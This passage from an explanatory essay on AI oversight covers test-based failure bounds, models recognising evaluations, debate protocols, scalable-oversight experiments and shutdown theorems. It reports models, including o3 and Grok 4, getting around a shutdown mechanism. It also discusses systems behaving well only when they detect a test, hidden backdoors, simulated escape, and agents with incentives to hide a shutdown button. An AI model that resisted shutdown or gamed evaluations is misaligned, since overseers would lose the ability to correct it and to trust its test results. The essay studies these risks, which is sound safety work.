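The same count applies to ordinary tasks. Suppose the ten bits encode two numbers from 0 to 31, and the task is to report whether the first is larger. Exactly one function does this correctly. If we allow mistakes on ten of the 1,024 inputs, the share of acceptable functions rises only to about 1 in 10²⁸⁵. Yet a single artificial neuron, trained on all 1,024 cases with a rule from the 1950s, always learns the correct function. Training measures errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them, rather than drawing functions at random, so the rarity of correct functions has little to do with whether training finds one.

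Yao replies that training follows a path through parameter space, and a typical path never meets a set as thin as the perfectly safe one. But an overseer who tolerates a small error only needs the path to come close to that set. Training paths head towards low loss, much as a ball rolling into a bowl settles near the bottom even though the lowest point has no area.

None of this shows that training finds safe systems. The neuron succeeded because it was trained on every input with the right answer, which no chatbot developer can arrange. Training selects a function based on its data and rewards, and if those are wrong, it can select an unsafe function just as efficiently. Counting functions doesn't help predict whether training will produce a safe system, so the overseer has to test the trained system.

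### What clean tests can show

Suppose a system fails each independent test with probability p. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the system would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all n tests, so statisticians call 3/n a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is 1 per cent after 300 tests without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

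Testing a system on a sample of inputs is one case where tolerating a small failure rate removes the barrier. The tester doesn't have to look inside the system, and the number of tests doesn't depend on how many possible inputs there are, so a language model with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts is no harder to sample than a boiler controller. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out a method that gives a certain answer for every program, and sampling offers neither certainty nor an answer for every program. But the tester does need a reliable way to tell whether each output is a failure.

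Yao points out that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once per billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days. At the same speed, the three billion tests needed to establish that rate would take about five weeks. That is demanding but possible, provided somebody can judge three billion outputs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically evaluate models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A model that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean three million failures in a billion queries.

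Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of test queries to a much larger one. Even when a model answers a query safely, there may be a small probability p that another attempt would produce the unwanted behaviour, so they estimate p for each query. They take the ten highest values, convert each to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. They then extend the line to predict p for the worst query in the larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They need fewer tests because they assume that the pattern among the riskiest queries continues beyond the data.

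Developers can also search for rare failures by training a model to produce them. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which collects failures by sampling from the original model and then trains on them. If a failure appears once in a billion responses, finding even the first example will take about a billion attempts on average.

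### When tests differ from use

The 3/n bound applies to real-world use only if the tests resemble random draws from that use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls it a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to make pre-release tests at OpenAI resemble real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched.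 They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not correct.

This method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues observe that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10 per cent, and a million clean conversations would only put an upper bound of three in a million on the rate, 30 times the true figure.

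A system that can recognise tests is a more serious problem, because it may behave well only when it thinks somebody is checking. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, fails with probability q when it doesn't, and misses a share u of the tests. The failure rate in testing is then uq, so n clean tests show only that

$$q\lesssim\frac{3}{un}$$

If the system fails to recognise 1 per cent of three million tests as tests, the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, u is zero and passing any number of tests gives no bound.

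Current models can often tell tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour, and it labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the runs from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, against 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It labelled the researchers' simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

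These results measure models' ability to recognise tests when asked. The bound still holds unless recognising a test changes how a model behaves, which Li and colleagues did not measure. The overseer can't use the same tests to rule out such a change, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would also pass them. She needs tests the model can't recognise, or evidence from inside the model.

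### Outputs that never reach probability zero

A low failure rate may still be too high. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, study what they call support-preserving training, which never reduces the probability of a previously possible output to zero. Common forms of RLHF are support-preserving. A language model normally turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, whose values can be tiny but never zero.

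Their proof is short. Let P(y) be the probability of output y before training, and let g(y) be the factor by which training multiplies it. The probability of a harmful output after training is

$$Q(\text{harm})=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} g(y)\,P(y)$$

If harmful outputs had positive probability before training and every g(y) is positive, the sum is also positive, but the theorem doesn't give its size. If harmful replies started at 1 per cent and training multiplied their probability by e⁻²⁰, they would appear about once in 50 billion replies. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that set some probabilities to exactly zero, such as one that can only choose from a list of approved replies. Dutt and colleagues argue that filters with limited computing power can't be relied on to remove all the remaining harm, but they don't claim that alignment is impossible.

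Whether a tiny probability matters depends on how often people use the system. If each query has an independent failure chance p, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

If p is one in a billion and the system answers a billion queries, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. That failure rate would be excellent if the failure were a bad recipe, but might not be acceptable if it helped somebody build a weapon. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about one in 100 billion, and demonstrating that rate by sampling alone would take 300 billion tests without a failure.

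Failure isn't inevitable in the long run just because its yearly probability never reaches zero. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent in the first year and developers halve it every year after that. The yearly chances then add up to less than 2 per cent, however long people use the system. If the yearly chance stays at 1 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 63 per cent.

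## Whether a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system

Sampling a billion outputs helps only if somebody can tell which are failures. That becomes difficult when a system writes a contract longer than anyone has time to read, or a proof that its overseer cannot follow. According to several arguments, an overseer can never reliably check a more capable system.

### Three versions of the claim

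The oldest version is the law of requisite variety, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. It concerns a controller who responds to disturbances and wants a good outcome every time. Suppose a striker can aim at nine parts of a goal, and each of the keeper's dives covers one of them. A keeper who knows three dives can save at most three of the nine shots, however fast he reacts. In general, if no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, a controller with r responses to d disturbances must accept at least d/r different outcomes. If we count an AI system's possible actions as disturbances, the law seems to imply that an overseer needs as many responses as the system has actions.

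That conclusion fails when one response can deal with many disturbances. A fuse has only two states, yet it protects a house from any appliance that draws too much current. An overseer who can block any action also needs only two responses, allow and block, but it is hard for her to know which one to use.

Gumbau Mezquita presents the second version as a dilemma. A supervisor weaker than the system can inspect only a limited set of inputs, so the system can behave well on those and badly on others. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this would need its own supervisor, which starts the endless chain of verifiers described earlier. He places debate and similar methods on a spectrum between these extremes and claims that the spectrum "has no safe interior".

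His proof of the first half fixes the supervisor's test inputs in advance, then constructs a system that misbehaves on other inputs. It doesn't cover a supervisor who picks her tests at random after the system is fixed. She can still use the 3/n bound. It also doesn't cover a supervisor who has help deciding where to look. If a system misbehaves only when it receives one particular password, random tests will almost certainly miss the misbehavior, but a rival system that has found the password can tell her to try it.

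The third version is an informal worry about training. If developers reward a model whenever a checker approves its answer, training favours whatever wins approval, including convincing mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a fact-checking experiment in which explanations written by language models made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

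All three arguments assume that the overseer works alone, and the last two also assume that she sees only finished answers. We can relax these assumptions by letting her ask questions and adding a second system that gains from exposing the first one's mistakes.

### A dispute over 1,024 receipts

Suppose Ann claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £51,300, when the true total is £51,200. Ben says she is wrong. The judge, Cara, can add only two numbers at a time and doesn't have time for the 1,023 additions a full check would take.

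Cara asks Ann for the total of each half. Ann gives £25,700 for the first 512 receipts and £25,600 for the rest, and Cara checks that these add up to £51,300. Since Ann's overall total is wrong, at least one of her half-totals must be wrong. Ben has worked out that the first half comes to £25,600, so he points to it, and Cara asks Ann to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, only one receipt is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ann has claimed £150 for it, but Cara looks at the receipt and sees that it is for £50.

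If Ann's total had been right, she could have given true figures throughout, and Ben could not have shown Cara a mistake. So whoever is right can win, and Cara only has to do ten additions and read one receipt. This procedure is a counterexample to the claim that an overseer must be able to do the work herself.

Cara needs Ben's help. If she had chosen a half at random each time, and only one receipt was wrong, she would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

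Cara could do even less work if Ann wrote out the running total after every receipt. Ben would point to the first wrong line, and Cara would check a single addition. Researchers call this cross-examination.

### What one untrusted system can prove

Computer scientists have studied this kind of checking since the 1980s through interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier to convince it that a claim is true. An honest prover can convince the verifier if the claim is true, but any prover will almost certainly fail if it is false.

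For example, suppose Ann says that two balls have different colours, but Cara is colour-blind and they look the same to her. Cara puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ann whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, Ann can only guess, so she would answer correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. If Ann keeps answering correctly, Cara can become confident that the colours differ without seeing the difference.

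A limited judge can check some answers without questioning whoever produced them. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku, even if they could not have solved it. Problems whose solutions a judge can check this way belong to a class called NP. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs, in which the judge does ask questions, cover PSPACE, the probably much larger class of problems that need only moderate memory but may take unlimited time.

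Shamir's result requires a full mathematical description of the task. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the result doesn't carry over to tasks that consult an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A person's judgment of whether a contract clause is fair is an oracle, so Shamir's theorem leaves out much of what an overseer wants to check.

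### Debate between two systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other while a person judges which has won. In one example, the systems are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the third statement would have ruled out Bali by mistake, so the debate has to continue until neither system has a reply that would change the judge's mind. It can still be short, because it follows one line of argument and leaves out everything else about the two places.

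Their theorem replaces the judge with a fast program H that reads a question q and the statements about it. With one statement x, the systems can settle any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which gives NP. If the second system may reply with y, the first wins only if it has an x that H accepts whatever y is. Further turns add further alternations:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$$

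If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this covers all of PSPACE. Chen and colleagues note that the result, unlike Shamir's theorem, still holds when the task consults an oracle.

In a first experiment, two systems took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier acting as judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent when it saw four. This was an easy case for debate because a system could choose which pixel to reveal but could not fake its value.

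The theorem assumes optimal play by systems with unlimited computing power. In the receipts dispute, that means Ben always points to a half that is wrong. If he makes one mistake, Ann's false total can win. Irving and colleagues therefore base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

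### Flaws that the honest side cannot find

Suppose Ann presents an argument with a million steps, one of which is false. Ben knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which half of the argument contains the flaw. If he guesses each time the argument is halved, he will reach the false step in about one debate in a million. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Cara can't solve it by rejecting every argument in which Ben fails to find a flaw, because he would also fail to find one in a sound argument.

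*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, restricts the argument to the steps of a procedure that both systems can carry out, such as a set of instructions for reviewing a contract. Some steps require human judgment. Either system can find a false step in the other's argument by carrying out the procedure itself. The honest system needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the task, and the number of human judgments needed to settle a dispute doesn't grow with the length of the task.

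That fixed number can still be enormous. People's judgments vary, so in one version of the protocol Ann reports a probability for each step, and if Ben objects, the judge checks it against a sample of human judgments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this version with a sample size of 192d² log 100, where d is about 150 times a constant K that limits how strongly small changes in people's judgments can affect the final answer. Even for K = 1, the sample is about 20 million judgments. If a contract is acceptable only when all 1,000 of its clauses are, K can be as high as 1,000, which makes the sample a million times larger. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, so a practical protocol might need many fewer judgments, but the theorem alone doesn't show that it would.

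In 2025 Brown-Cohen and others proposed prover–estimator debate. Ann breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Ben estimates the probability that each is true, so he no longer has to find the false step. According to Holland and colleagues' summary, an honest side can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent if the argument is stable, which roughly means that slight changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of its million steps is false doesn't meet this condition. If each step independently has a 99.9999 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 37 per cent. The guarantee may therefore not cover a long proof with no redundancy.

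Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, return to systems with unlimited computing power and ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They use cross-examination. One system writes out the result of every step in a computation, the other names a step, and the judge reads that name, the step's result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, she reads at most

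$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits, which is 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, she must be able to read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads fewer has too few possible paths through the debate to take every input bit into account. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the cost at around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum, and their upper bound rises with the size of the computation.

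The paper lists limited computing power as an open problem. Its result assumes that the second system can always find the error, so it doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Doing without a rival

Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful, so they ask whether a single prover could be enough, even for tasks that consult human judgment. A 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that, in general, it is not. If the result depends on every human answer being reported correctly, the verifier has to check every report, because there is no rival prover to point out a false one.

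Chen and colleagues propose relaxing the problem to cover only error-tolerant tasks, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. A prover can then change the result only by falsifying more than that fraction of the answers, which spot checks are likely to catch. By the 3/n bound, about 300 random checks are usually enough if ε is 1 per cent. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could also try to change its earlier answers partway through. The protocol prevents this by making the prover start by sending checksums, which are short summaries computed from all the answers.

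Their leading example, a contract, is not error-tolerant, because one bad clause is enough to make it unacceptable. They suggest that asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer could make many tasks error-tolerant. That protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't help much with the contract. With 1,000 clauses and three people per clause, a prover can hide a bad clause by falsifying two of the 3,000 answers. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two, the verifier would have to check more than three-quarters of the answers.

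Zhang and colleagues drop a different assumption, that the verifier does every check correctly. In their example, an organiser tests the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by picking one of its J requirements at random and checking it. If there is a conflict, she finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI system tells her. More checks make her less likely to accept a bad schedule. But the protocol rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so each check is also a chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If she does each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, a good schedule survives 20 checks with probability 67 per cent and 50 checks with probability 36 per cent. Dividing a review into small checks therefore helps only if it makes each check sufficiently easier.

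### What a debate conveys besides the verdict

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in other ways. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a system has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Many true pieces of evidence would show this, and the system could choose the ones that suggest neglected maintenance. The judge would correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe, but she might also form a view about who is to blame, which nobody had asked her to assess.

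Their theorem, published in September 2026, concerns the doubly efficient protocol. One system shifts every probability it reports up or down by a small amount Δ, with the direction depending on a hidden fact. If Δ is below 1/(16d), the system wins about as often as it would without the shift. The information the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until little remains to reveal. For d = 150, the limit on Δ is about 0.0004, so this formula suggests that revealing most of the fact would take millions of rounds.

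The theorem measures how much someone could in principle learn from the debate, but Holland and colleagues did not test whether judges' beliefs change. The shifted reports are also slightly false, so the theorem shows that the protocol tolerates small inaccuracies, which is not quite the same as showing that an honest debater can mislead. In another of their examples, which involves no false statement, a system has to find one marked entry in a list that contains several. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and the system picks among them at random, so the entry it returns is a clue to which half that is.

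As a partial remedy, they let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W reports as well as a single report. This can detect a persistent shift about √W times smaller than a single-report challenge can, but it gives the judge more work. It would not stop a system from choosing between equally true pieces of evidence, because it only detects inaccurate reports.

### What experiments have measured

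In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to catch or resist the other. They used up to 14 models, rated from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. For each game, they fitted lines relating a model's general rating to its skill in each role, then used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were rated 400 points higher than the first overseer.

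| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for several steps of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Extra steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Two steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time will both succeed only 64 per cent of the time.

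The figure for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All four estimates are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart. The researchers prompted the models to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do it better. Their debates were exchanges of arguments without the cross-examination that the stronger theorems rely on.

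The trends within the data are more encouraging. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at persuading a judge. In Backdoor Code, they produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot.

Other experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues report that human and AI judges were more accurate under debate in studies from 2023 and 2024. Many of the human judges' errors under consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opposing debater is meant to prevent.

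In the researchers' own simulations, one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. The answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the other model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most defences. No people took part, so these results don't show how reliably a human would carry out such checks.

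Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, change the goal from judging each answer correctly to limiting the rate of violations. Several weak overseers score each action that a stronger agent proposes, and compare it with a safe default such as doing nothing. The agent pays a penalty in proportion to the difference, multiplied by a caution level λ. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate and η is the size of the adjustment. Adding up T of these changes gives

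$$\text{violation rate}=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}$$

When λ is high enough, the agent always takes the safe default, so λ cannot keep rising. The last term therefore cannot stay above zero, so the long-run rate is at most α. In tests on software repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with adversarial goals, and the violation rate closely matched the target.

This guarantee requires somebody to recognise each violation after it happens, so it doesn't cover mistakes the overseers never notice. A target of 1 per cent also permits ten violations in every thousand actions, however serious they are. And some tasks, such as flying a plane, have no safe default, because an autopilot can't stop in mid-air.

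### Tasks without checkable steps

The receipts dispute was easy to settle because the total depends only on the totals of the two halves, and anybody can read a single receipt. Some tasks have no small facts like a receipt for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The same is true of a claim about a private conversation that nobody recorded.

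In other tasks, the small facts are matters of opinion. Zhang and colleagues restrict their proofs to claims with a definite truth value, which excludes many questions about whether a policy is fair or a novel is moving. The theorems about debate with human judgment can cover such questions because they define the right answer by people's judgments, but then the verdict is only as good as those judgments.

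People may also judge a step poorly when they see it in isolation. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their assessments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A system may also reach a correct answer without an argument it could break into steps. A model trained on a million scans might recognise a tumour correctly but be unable to give reasons that a judge could check one by one.

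Forecasts are also difficult because nobody can check them until the outcome is known. Two systems can settle who wins a game of Go by playing it in front of the judge, who only has to count the score. But for an economic policy whose effects will take 20 years to appear, the judge has to rely on forecasts.

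## Theorems about agents that resist being shut down

An overseer who cannot check a system's plans might still be able to switch it off, provided the system doesn't stop her. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that accepts correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four parts of their definition. A corrigible agent:

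- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

Soares and colleagues found it hard to write a utility function that produces this behaviour. Suppose Ann's cleaning robot expects a utility of 10 from continuing its work, and Ann assigns a utility of 3 to shutting down when she presses a button. The robot does better if she never presses it, so it has a reason to hide the button. If she raises the figure to 12, the robot has a reason to press the button itself, or to misbehave until she does. Only a utility of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and that figure has to change whenever the utility the robot expects from its work changes.

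Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, proposed a correcting term that adjusts the figure automatically. If carrying on has an expected utility of V, the term makes shutting down worth V as well. When the probability of a press is p, the robot's expected utility is

$$pV+(1-p)V=V$$

The robot therefore gains nothing by changing p, but it also gains nothing from a working button. If the wire breaks and repairing it would lower the robot's utility by 0.1, the robot leaves it broken, which violates the third part of the definition. Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which agents of this kind fail to be safe to shut down.

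### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks for less than full corrigibility. He wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press.

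His First Theorem states that an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, while an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably try to cause one. It has six conditions:

- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present options.
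- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: if two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it ranks them equally.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: the agent's preferences are transitive, as Arrow required of collective rankings.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher probability of X and a correspondingly lower probability of Y.

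To see how the proof works, suppose Ann will press the button with probability 30 per cent if the robot leaves it alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent her and 90 per cent if it tries to provoke her. Let P stand for what the robot expects after a press and U for what it expects otherwise. By backward induction, its three actions amount to these gambles:

| Action | Gamble |
|---|---|
| Leave | 0.3 P + 0.7 U |
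| Prevent | 0.1 P + 0.9 U |
| Cause | 0.9 P + 0.1 U |

P and U differ slightly from row to row because each history includes the robot's attempt to influence the button. The condition about attempted manipulation makes those differences irrelevant, and the conditions on transitivity and shifted lotteries let us treat each of them as the same in every row. The better chances condition then implies that the robot ranks "prevent" first if it prefers U to P, and "cause" first if it prefers P to U.

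This argument doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between U and P, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. The theorem keeps the assumptions of option set independence and transitivity and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts before either an early or a late shutdown. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. Suppose it has no preference between three facts with an early shutdown and two facts with a late one. Completeness implies that it ranks them equally. It prefers four facts with an early shutdown to three, so by transitivity it prefers four with an early shutdown to two with a late one. The same reasoning shows that each early outcome can tie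 with at most one late outcome. There are 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome, and at most six are ties, so the agent prefers one outcome to the other in at least 30.

The Third Theorem concerns what such an agent would give up to keep running. It assumes that the agent cares only about when the button is pressed and how well it does at each moment, and that it is at least slightly patient. Suppose it would rather find four facts today and eight tomorrow than five on each day. If it also prefers five facts on each day to five today followed by a shutdown, then by transitivity it prefers four today and eight tomorrow to five today and a shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to keep running tomorrow. More patient agents would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

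Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for solutions. A developer can be sure that an agent won't interfere with the button only if she is sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look, he found no condition that a useful agent could clearly learn to violate and whose violation would clearly prevent it from interfering.

### What a request to stop changes

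Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out what an agent learns when somebody asks it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would otherwise carry on might prefer to stop once asked, because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cares about respecting requests also isn't indifferent to whether it has tried to block one, so it violates one of the theorem's conditions.

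Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering with the button. He doubts anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because developers cannot yet explain or predict much of what their systems do. Thorstad answers that developers need this training only if the agent would otherwise ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe, and the theorem doesn't show that it would.

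Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't predict a catastrophe. But developers want a shutdown button mainly in case training goes wrong, and an agent that has learned the wrong goals may not treat a request as a reason to stop.

The experiments that Thorstad reviews fit his view better than the more alarming one. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown and kept solving problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to shut down eliminated resistance in three leading models. Unclear instructions therefore explain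 much of the behaviour. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so they provide little evidence about how an agent with a strong reason to continue would behave.

### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Thornley proposes dropping completeness. Suppose Ben has no preference between working as a nurse and working as a carpenter. If he ranked the two jobs equally, an extra £1 a year for nursing would make him prefer nursing. If he still has no preference after the extra pound, his preferences are incomplete, like the partial orders over populations that Eckersley recommends.

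The fact-finding agent could have this kind of gap between every early outcome and every late one. It would still prefer more facts to fewer for a given shutdown time, but would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. This pattern is transitive, so it shows that the Second Theorem's conclusion depends on completeness. Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent that knows what each action will lead to picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

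Real outcomes are uncertain, so Thornley also proved that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it for two plans X and Y that could each result in the same set of lengths. The agent chooses X if

$$\sum_{l} u(X\mid l)>\sum_{l} u(Y\mid l)$$

where u(X | l) is the utility of plan X if the trajectory has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent acts as though it couldn't affect them.

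Suppose a robot's work is worth 10 if it shuts down early and 20 if it shuts down late, with equal probability. Blocking the shutdown button would take time, reducing these values to 9 and 19, but would raise the chance of a late shutdown to 99 per cent. Expected utility would rise from 15 to 18.9, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would block the button. A robot following Neutrality+ would instead compare the unweighted sums, 10 + 20 = 30 and 9 + 19 = 28, and leave the button alone. If blocking the button didn't reduce the value of the robot's work, the sums would be equal and Neutrality+ would give the robot no reason to leave the button alone.

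Thorstad objects that longer trajectories are often better for people too. If a short run collects 2 coins and a long one collects 100, an agent that chooses between them at random averages 51, and the loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning. It compares an agent only with the best performance for the trajectory length it chose.

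### Whether incomplete preferences invite exploitation

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose an agent expects five facts and an early shutdown. Somebody offers to swap this for three facts and a late shutdown, and the agent, having no preference between the two, may accept. It may then accept a second swap, for four facts and an early shutdown. After both swaps, it has lost a fact and gained nothing. Some writers on AI safety cite "coherence theorems" to argue that advanced agents will avoid such losses by acting as expected-utility maximisers, which would give them complete preferences.

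Thornley replied in a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*, that no theorem establishes this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximises expected utility. But completeness is one of those conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that agents with incomplete preferences will suffer. An agent can also protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. For example, after giving up five facts with an early shutdown, it would refuse four facts with an early shutdown.

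This policy prevents the loss, but it also makes the agent reliably keep the late shutdown and reject the early one at the second swap, whereas POST requires it to choose between different lengths at random. After certain earlier choices, an agent that protects itself this way can therefore act as though it preferred to run for longer.

One critic responded that, by the same reasoning, somebody could announce that there are no voting impossibility theorems because not everybody accepts Arrow's conditions, and then accuse everyone who cites them of an error. The comparison is fair to the extent that a theorem still exists when somebody rejects one of its premises. But Thornley's argument is narrower than his title. He was disputing the specific claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility will accept avoidable losses, and a theorem that assumes completeness cannot establish this for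 agents with incomplete preferences.

Another participant thought that somebody who dismissed the voting theorems would be partly right, since Arrow's theorem doesn't cover approval voting, which works reasonably well. But the participant added that nobody has a comparable example of a safe advanced AI. Thornley's policy shows that incomplete preferences need not lead to exploitation, but it doesn't show whether developers can train useful agents to have them.

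### Training agents to be neutral

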